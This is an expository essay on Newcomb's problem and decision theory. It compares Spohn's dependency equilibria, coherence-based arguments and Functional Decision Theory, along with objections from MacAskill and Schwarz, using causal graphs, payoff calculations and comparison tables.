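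In his example, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that their choices match 75% of the time:

Cooperating: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

Defecting: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

Neither act is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The game has a similar equilibrium for every probability x that a player cooperates. A cooperator's partner must cooperate with probability (1 + x)/2 and a defector's partner with probability x/2, which makes both acts worth 1 + x. Both players defect and get 1 when x = 0, and both cooperate and get 2 when x = 1, which is the best joint outcome of any dependency equilibrium in this game.

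The game theorist Robert Aumann had already allowed for correlated choices, but he assumed that a player who departs from the plan can't expect the other player's behaviour to change with hers. Defecting then still gives her a higher payoff, so mutual cooperation is not one of Aumann's equilibria. Spohn's players take the correlation into account when they consider a different act.

But Spohn's definition is very permissive. Every Nash equilibrium counts as a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains one. Spohn proved that any pair of acts also counts if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. To get cooperation, he must also assume that rational players will settle on the equilibrium that is best for them both.

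The undefined probabilities make the definition looser still. Spohn describes Newcomb's problem as a game in which the predictor wants only to be right, and in one of its dependency equilibria the chooser takes both boxes after the predictor has foreseen one. This outcome qualifies because the definition allows us to suppose that the chooser would have taken one box if the predictor had foreseen two. The predictor would then have been wrong either way, so it has nothing to regret. *Dependency equilibria* (2024), a mathematical study, proposes two alternative definitions for cases with zero probabilities. Stricter definitions have drawbacks too. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter one under which some Nash equilibria no longer qualify as dependency equilibria.

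If Ann's choice depends on Ben's and Ben's depends on hers, the causation seems circular. Spohn answers that their states of mind influence each other, over a period long enough for influence to pass back and forth, and that each act then follows from the agent's own state. The acts themselves don't influence each other. *Reflexive Decision and Game Theory*, an article about his later research project, gives the example of prisoners who have come to think alike after working together for years. Their choices have a common cause and so are correlated, like a fever and a cough from the same illness.

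That explains how old partners could expect to act alike, but Ann's decision tonight can't change the influence she and Ben have already had on each other. Spohn went further, holding that rational players should regard their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated. He granted that one could also describe the prisoners as wholly separate, in which case both should defect.

In the dialogue at the end of Spohn's article, his opponent asks why a prisoner shouldn't break the entanglement, since she would be better off. Spohn calls this the hardest question of all. In the toxin puzzle, someone who fails to commit herself loses the prize, but a prisoner who breaks her commitment seems to harm only her partner. He falls back on claiming that cooperation is one rational option, which he thinks is enough to stop the argument that players must defect in every round of a repeated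 game. This is much weaker than his earlier statement that anything but cooperation would be irrational. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, still treats the players' choices as causally independent and gives up only the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

### Whether this is evidential decision theory again

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to players who are uncertain about one another, to study agents who cooperate because their own choices are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. This evidential use makes it natural to suspect that Spohn has brought back EDT under another name.

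Spohn expected this objection and admitted that the reversed arrow can only stand for an evidential relation. He replied that he counts such a relation only when the decision itself is the common cause, which is why his theory still differs from EDT on the smoking gene case.

Whether Spohn's theory is also causal depends on what counts as the agent's act. Stern says causal decision theorists believe that a correlation between what an agent does and what she can't cause should be irrelevant to her choice. Spohn's simpler graph fails this test if her act is taking a box, because taking it doesn't cause the prediction and he counts the correlation anyway. His fuller graph passes if her act is deciding. Price and Liu raise the possibility that declining the $1,000 might really cause the predictor to have supplied the million, but Spohn can't appeal to this because he rejects backward causation.

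Spohn could avoid the charge by giving up the simpler graph and ranking decisions directly by what they cause. No arrow would then need to run backwards, but he would also have to give up the claim that the familiar causal rule for ranking acts recommends taking one box.

Schwarz raises a moral objection to one-boxing theories in general, including Spohn's by name. Suppose the money will go to a hospital, and a person objectively ought to do whatever would in fact have the best results. Taking both boxes brings the hospital $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. A morally perfect chooser can work this out without knowing what is in the box, so she knows she ought to take both. Under a one-boxing theory, she would be irrational to do what she knows she ought to do. Schwarz would prefer a theory on which this can't happen.

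Spohn could answer that she should have decided on one box earlier, when her decision could still help the hospital get the million. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what she should do now. Spohn already accepts that taking both boxes is the better act once the decision has had its other effects. If the money is for the hospital, it is harder to see why an earlier decision should keep her from giving it another $1,000.

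### The argument from psychological coherence

Viger and colleagues accept Spohn's advice but support it with an account of what makes a person rational. They imagine a game show in which a single parent takes one box and wins the million, while a graduate student in philosophy takes both and wins $1,000. The predictor had asked the student only about her philosophy degree.

They argue that a person is rational only if her beliefs, desires and decisions mostly fit together over time. A rational choice therefore has to fit her earlier states of mind, on which the predictor based its prediction. So her choice and the contents of the box are not independent, and the dominance argument fails. They reject Lewis's standard reading of "if she had taken both boxes" for the same reason. On that reading, a tiny miracle turns a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last moment, and they say that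 such a choice would be irrational because it would clash with her history.

This is a good explanation of why the predictor succeeds, but it gives a two-boxer little reason to change her mind. The dominance argument requires only causal independence, and a choice can fit a person's past without influencing what her past has already caused. Coherence doesn't favour one-boxing either. The philosophy student's choice fits her earlier convictions at least as well as the parent's choice does the parent's, and leaving the $1,000 would have been incoherent for her.

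Viger and colleagues also rely on the principle that someone who wants money should do whatever reliably brings the most of it. They insist that their argument is not merely evidential, because the predictor's record shows that a causal process links the choice to the box. But they also say that the agent's final choice doesn't cause the million to be there but "reveals her nature". A two-boxer can accept both statements. If the choice only reveals what the agent is like, it is valuable to someone who wants the million only as good news.

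They compare the problem to a game in which the player may first take the $1,000, but the lid of that box is connected to a trapdoor that drops the million 99% of the time. They expect that hardly anyone would open the lid, and think Newcomb's problem is closer to this game than to a choice between boxes whose contents are fixed. But Mackie and Lewis would also leave the lid shut, because opening it can cause the player to lose the million, whereas taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem has no effect on the million.

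Viger and colleagues have a better answer to people who hope to outwit the predictor. Someone might convince herself that she will take one box, infer that the predictor must be convinced too, and then take both. They reply that a person who reasons this way will have left signs of it, so the predictor will usually have foreseen that she would change her mind.

They deny that the version with transparent boxes shows one-boxing to be irrational. Like Meacham, they object that a player who can see the contents could falsify any prediction, which contradicts the predictor's 99% record. A player whose choices would fulfil any prediction would average $500,500 if the predictor chose at random. They accept that the game makes sense if players who defy predictions are rare, and still favour one box because it makes the million most likely to be there. But a player who can already see the million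 doesn't need to make it likely, so she needs some other reason to leave the $1,000.

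## 2017: how close each theory comes to intervening on a decision function

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives such a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares, who set it out in 2017, think a person should treat her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The predictor worked out what this function would return before deciding whether to fill the box. So when the player imagines the function returning "take both", she should also imagine that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, even though she can see the million in it.

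Yudkowsky and Soares list several people who had explored similar ideas: Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier, Drescher, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai and Yudkowsky himself. The list leaves out Horgan, Fisher and Hurley. Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, complained that the theory closely resembled Fisher's and Gauthier's and that the version he read mentioned neither.

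### The changed variable

In terms of causal graphs, each theory tells the agent to choose the act a that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E(V | …) is her expected payoff, x is what she has observed, P is her probabilities and G is her graph. The "do" stands for an intervention. Under CDT she sets the variable for what her body does, while under FDT she sets the variable for the function's output on inputs P, G and x.

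In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent's graph has one arrow from the output of her decision function to her act and another to the prediction. It has the same shape as the usual graph, with the function in place of the predisposition. Setting the output to "one box" makes a full box 99% likely and gives an expected payoff of $990,000, while setting it to "both boxes" gives $11,000.

Someone who knows she follows FDT can be almost certain she will take one box, and so 99% confident that the box is full. On Eells's reasoning, taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more. But under FDT, to imagine taking both she has to imagine her decision function returning a different output, which also changes the prediction.

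The formulas also handle observations differently, which matters when the boxes are transparent. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees, while an FDT agent keeps the same probabilities and uses the observation to select the variable she intervenes on, which is the function's output for that observation.

(The agent's model includes a variable for the result of the very calculation she is performing. This sounds circular, but she only needs a name for the result, not its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build models that refer to themselves in this way.)

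### Dependence without a common cause

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arrow from the function to the prediction with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336. Anyone who reads one display can be confident of what the other shows, although neither calculator influences the other.

Two calculators on Earth probably share some history, which could be a common cause of their agreement. If aliens on the other side of the universe discovered arithmetic independently and built their own calculator, no shared event in the past would explain why it gave the same answer as one on Earth. They would agree because they compute the same function.

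Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe is copying down what a calculator in Paris shows, she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown a different number. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent varies whatever subjunctively depends on her function's output and holds everything else fixed.

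### What each theory varies

The table compares FDT with the earlier theories. The last column shows whether the thing the agent supposes to be different must exist before the prediction.

| Theory | What she supposes different | What she holds fixed | Must it come before the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horgan | Her act | How reliably the prediction matches the act | No |
| Fisher | Her disposition from the critical point on | Whatever the disposition does not influence | Yes |
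| Meacham, evidential | Her strategy for every situation | Her initial beliefs about what goes with each strategy | No |
| Meacham, causal | Her strategy for every situation | Whatever the strategy does not influence | Yes |
| Spohn | Her decision | Whatever the decision does not influence | Yes |
| Hurley | The joint act of a pair | Whatever happens outside the pair | No, but she needs a partner |
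| FDT | The output of her decision function | Whatever does not depend on that output | No |

Fisher and Spohn come closest to FDT in what they vary. A disposition or a decision, like the output of a function, can lead to both the act and the prediction. But dispositions and decisions exist at particular times, and a prediction can be their effect only if it comes later. The output of a function has no date, since 6288 + 1048 was 7336 before anyone built a calculator. Horgan's reading and Meacham's evidential rule don't depend on dates either, but that is because they rely on correlations, which can hold between a present choice and a past event.

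The next table gives the verdicts when the predictor models how the agent decides. An asterisk marks an inference from the theory's rule.

| Theory | Standard problem | Prediction before her birth | Million visible in a transparent box | Smoking lesion | Identical reasoner out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horgan | One box | One box* | Both boxes* | Abstain* | Leave the $1,000* |
| Fisher | One box | Both boxes* | One box* | Smoke | Take the $1,000* |
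| Meacham, evidential | One box | One box | One box | Smoke, if the lesion works only through desire* | Leave the $1,000* |
| Meacham, causal | One box, if she already follows the strategy | Both boxes | One box, on the same condition* | Smoke* | Take the $1,000* |
| Spohn | One box, if she decided early | Both boxes* | One box, if she decided early* | Smoke | Open |
| FDT | One box | One box | One box | Smoke | Leave the $1,000 |

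Hurley's theory gives no support for one-boxing in any of the predictor cases, because the predictor isn't a partner.

The agreement on the standard problem depends on assuming that the predictor models the agent's reasoning. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it needn't. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could go by where people come from. Its prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's function, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Abram Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

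Fisher and Spohn have to make the same concession, which they also make for a predictor who only tests genes. Horgan doesn't, because his chooser only needs to know how often the predictor is right. Someone who thinks the predictor's record is reason enough to take one box should therefore prefer Horgan's theory to FDT.

### A prediction older than the agent

Suppose the predictor examined the universe a billion years ago and worked out from its state what the chooser would do. Her decision can't have caused a prediction older than she is, so Spohn's arrow from the decision to the prediction must be removed. Some early state of the universe caused both the prediction and, through a much longer chain of events, her decision. This is Eells's graph, with the early state as the hidden factor, and she should take both boxes.

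Spohn's reversed arrow doesn't support one-boxing here, because Spohn reverses arrows only between an act and the other effects of the decision, and this prediction isn't one of them. If the chooser leaves the early state out of her graph, the rule for common causes adds an arrow from its earlier effect, the prediction, to its later effect, her decision. Removing the decision node extends that arrow to her act, and truncation then cuts it. On Spohn's theory, she should take both boxes whether or not the early state appears in the graph. Spohn's idea that she may have been committed all along doesn't support one-boxing either, because she could not have been committed before she existed.

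The age of the prediction makes no difference to Horgan. Before the chooser knows what she will do, she can still be 99% confident that the prediction will match her choice, so she should take one box. FDT gives the same answer if the predictor had to work out what her decision function would return. If the predictor only noticed some feature of the early universe that usually leads to one-boxers, an FDT agent should treat that feature like the lesion and take both boxes.

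### Boxes that the agent can see into

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version with transparent boxes, the predictor provides the million only if it foresees that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. On seeing the million, an FDT agent compares two outputs for that observation:

Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 × q

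Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 × q

She should leave the $1,000 whatever q is. If q is 1, as it should be, the value of leaving it is $990,010 and the value of taking it is $11,000. In calculating the second value, an agent who is looking at a million dollars gives most of the weight to the possibility that she would have been looking at an empty box.

Horgan's theory and FDT differ here. On Horgan's theory, once the chooser sees the million, she knows that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so her confidence in a match is no longer independent of her act and she should take both. Schwarz allows that Horgan's reading of "if she took both, she would get $1,000" can be natural when a predictor is very reliable, but he notes that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering situations where the agent never gets to perform it. For instance, an FDT agent who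 considers refusing a blackmailer imagines never receiving the threat. No reading of "if she refused" covers that situation, because she doesn't refuse anything in it. Schwarz therefore advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop the claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to speak only of what would happen if FDT recommended something different.

Horgan's chooser also has a reason to avoid looking in the boxes. Blindfolded, she would take one box and expect $990,000. Once she has seen the contents, she will take both, and a good predictor will have foreseen this. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection against EDT, whose followers would pay for the blindfold. They find it alarming that a rational person would expect to lose by learning the truth.

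Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes to a story by Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The figures match those for the boxes, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. They suspect that the difference is only in the framing. But the passenger, unlike someone facing Newcomb's predictor, has made a promise to a person who saved her life. If she cares about that, she has a reason to pay under CDT as well.

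MacAskill's own example removes any such motive. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right box, and it left a note saying that it did predict this. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

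Under FDT, she should take the left box. If her function returns "left" when she finds the note, she almost certainly never finds one, and she saves $100. The chance of dying is so small that paying the $100 would be better only if she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill objects that she can see the bomb. He proposes that under any acceptable theory, a person who is certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

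Meacham's evidential rule gives the same advice as FDT, because it also evaluates a strategy from before she read the note. Horgan's chooser would pay the $100, as would Spohn's and Fisher's if the predictor died before she was born. The example is therefore mainly an objection to the two theories that best handle old predictions and visible contents. Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted a similar but milder result. In one of their cases, an agent can pay a blackmailer $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. They say she should refuse even after receiving the threat, provided that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one in 1,000 of those who refuse. One can defend that policy to someone who hasn't yet received a threat, but it is much harder to defend taking the left box to the one person in a trillion trillion who sees the bomb.

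### The lesion and a better test

FDT permits smoking in the lesion case because a lesion doesn't model anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for an agent who can't tell which of two functions she is running. She has the function of someone who enjoys smoking if she has the lesion, and of someone who slightly dislikes it if she doesn't. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. If she supposes that the first function returns "smoke", p stays the same and the expected value rises by $1,000 × p, so she should smoke.

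They nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation requires the agent to live among people who decide differently from her, and to know neither this nor what she enjoys.

They prefer an example about termites. An agent hears a rumour that her house has an infestation that will cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether this is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000. It sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. She receives the letter. Under EDT she should pay, since paying would prove that she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because paying would still be proof even if she knew all her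 own motives.

Horgan's principle leads to the same mistake. The letter makes her certain that she will either pay and have a sound house or refuse and have termites, and this certainty doesn't depend on which she expects to do. Under the principle, she should therefore hold it fixed and pay.

Under FDT she should refuse. Let t be her probability of termites before the letter arrives. A policy of paying costs $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, and refusing costs $1,000,000 × t. The policy affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. Fisher's rule and both versions of Meacham's give the same answer, because they also compare ways of responding to a letter that might never have arrived. Horgan's theory is close to FDT when the predictor hides its prediction, but it provides no way to distinguish a predictor that responds to the agent from a fact about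 her house.

### A twin out of reach

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, using the same sums as in the case of Ann and Ben. If the twin lives on a distant planet and developed the same way of reasoning independently, there is no common cause. Each gets $1,000,000 if their shared function returns "leave the $1,000" and $1,000 if it returns "take it".

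Nozick had objected that two people who know their choices will match aren't entitled to ignore the mismatched outcomes while they are still reasoning. An FDT agent can answer that if the twins run the same function on the same inputs, a mismatch is impossible, because the function would have to return two different values.

Under Fisher's rule, the agent should take the money, because a different disposition in her would change nothing on the other planet and the twins have no shared upbringing to vary instead. Under Meacham's evidential rule, she should leave it if her following a strategy is evidence that her twin follows it too. The verdict under Spohn's theory depends on which of his statements one relies on. He thought rational players could regard their decisions as entangled without having communicated, but he explained the entanglement by an influence that is missing here.

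Hurley would also have the twins leave the money, but for different reasons. Her players ask what they can bring about together and need a goal that both accept. The twins in FDT can be selfish, as long as they decide in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten selfish voters who each have to spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT and know this, each can conclude that voting is worth $999,000 to her. If one of them decided by some unrelated method, this reasoning would no longer apply to her, although Hurley's might.

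The step that lets FDT treat a distant twin's choice as depending on the agent's also has less attractive results. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. Fisher's rule avoids this because the man's disposition has no influence on his father. It seems difficult to keep the verdict about the twin and reject the one about the father, since in both cases a relevantly similar person runs the same function and is beyond the agent's influence.

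### Supposing that a function returns what it does not

An FDT agent evaluates two outputs in Newcomb's problem, but on a given input her function returns only one. To evaluate the other, she has to suppose something mathematically false, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it has no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula avoids the problem only by requiring a graph that already shows what else would be different if the function's output were different. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for graphs that include mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

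Schwarz points out that mathematicians often assume a falsehood to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, falsely supposing that her function returned "take both" would let her conclude that the box is both empty and full. It is also unclear whether she may hold fixed what FDT returns in all other problems when she supposes that it returns something different in one. If she may not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

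Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions about predictors. The comparison with mathematicians helps an agent who is still deliberating and doesn't yet know which output is the real one, but it helps less once she can work out that FDT one-boxes. They also argue that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act but has to imagine several. Schwarz doesn't accept the parallel, because someone who imagines taking one box can imagine a world in which her decision procedure leads her to take it, which is not logically impossible.

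MacAskill doubts that the graph has a correct form. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute the same function if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it means "negative". Nothing about the machines themselves determines which meaning is correct, so he concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

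One could reply that the label doesn't matter, because the foreign display varies systematically with the sum, just as a predictor's notes vary with what the agent would do, whatever symbols it uses. But the difficulty returns in another form, because with enough ingenuity one can match almost any complicated process to the steps of a calculation. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, in which case an agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice.

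He also asks what distinguishes a lesion from a predictor. Suppose a physical condition makes people one-boxers and also puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, they should take both boxes. If instead a person sees the condition, infers that someone will take one box and puts the money in, FDT seems to recommend one-boxing. But that person might only half understand what they are doing, and somewhere between the two cases a tiny change would have to reverse the advice. Spohn and Fisher must similarly decide whether a given cause is part of the agent's decision or disposition, but they can use ordinary causal evidence to do so.

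None of the earlier theories requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, because she could have acted differently, made a different decision, or had a different disposition or strategy. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't likewise have her suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar change, in which she asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so she would still have to imagine the predictor predicting as though that function behaved like the other one.

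That objection doesn't affect Fisher in the ordinary case, because a predictor who examines a person with a different disposition will find that disposition. It applies when the prediction was made before the agent existed or when the agent can't influence the other reasoner. Fisher and Spohn disagree with FDT in those cases. They avoid the impossible supposition by giving up the verdicts that seem to require it.

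Meacham's evidential rule keeps those verdicts, but its assumptions about the agent's initial beliefs may hide the difficulty. The rule works because those beliefs leave open which strategy she will follow. If they included all of mathematics and the fact that she follows the rule, she could work out what it recommends. Every other strategy would then have probability zero, and the formula would leave its value undefined. To evaluate those strategies, she would need probabilities conditional on a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential version of FDT would need them too.

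By mid-2026, bloggers were arguing about FDT again. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog says that the theory is too underspecified to give any real recommendations, and that the recommendations its defenders attribute to it are extremely implausible. A reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, grants that FDT may be poorly defined but proposes well-defined variants that would achieve what FDT attempted. Such a variant could answer the charge of vagueness, but it would have to specify what to do in the cases of the Scots, the half-understanding helper and the bomb. More exact answers to these cases would make it easier to tell whether the variant improves on Fisher or Meacham.

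### Newcomb's Revenge

In Schwarz's story "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon rewards people for being two-boxers in the original problem. Schwarz directed the story at FDT, Fisher and Meacham together, and used it against the claim that one-boxers do better overall. It also applies to Spohn's advice to commit to one box without knowing whether one will ever meet a predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already addressed problems like this. They admit that a mind reader could reward people for what they would do in some other problem, and that no theory is safe from this. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, as it does in Newcomb's problem but not in the demon's game.

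Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each game favours people with a certain disposition. He adds that a two-boxer can also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the box, which she can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on what people do, yet that agent always loses while others may win.

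A better reply doesn't need the notion of fairness. If the vengeful demon is no more far-fetched than the original predictor, as Schwarz holds, then neither is a flattering demon, who puts a million in the box only for people who would take *one* box in the original problem. Let n be the probability of meeting the original predictor, r that of the vengeful demon and f that of the flattering one. If all three are right 99% of the time, a policy of one-boxing in the original problem is better when:

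n × $979,000 + f × $980,000 > r × $980,000

If the two demons are equally likely, their effects cancel out, and one-boxing is better for any n above zero. Someone who has no idea which demons exist therefore has some reason to be a one-boxer. This assumes that ignorance justifies giving the demons equal probabilities, which is open to dispute.

A reader told Schwarz that rewards for trustworthiness are common and vengeful demons rare. Experience supports this, and it may be a better guide than symmetry. Schwarz answered that the case for FDT may then depend on treating people as if they wanted only money or pleasure. People also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and someone with those concerns can be trustworthy without following FDT.

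Bentham's Bulldog argues that how well one-boxers do over a lifetime is irrelevant, because decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A reader objected that this wins the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests resolving this dispute by treating FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. FDT would then be close to Burgess's advice about what to do before the prediction, which causal decision theorists already accept. But FDT was meant to guide people who have made no commitment, and under this reading they would need some further reason to act as though they had made one.
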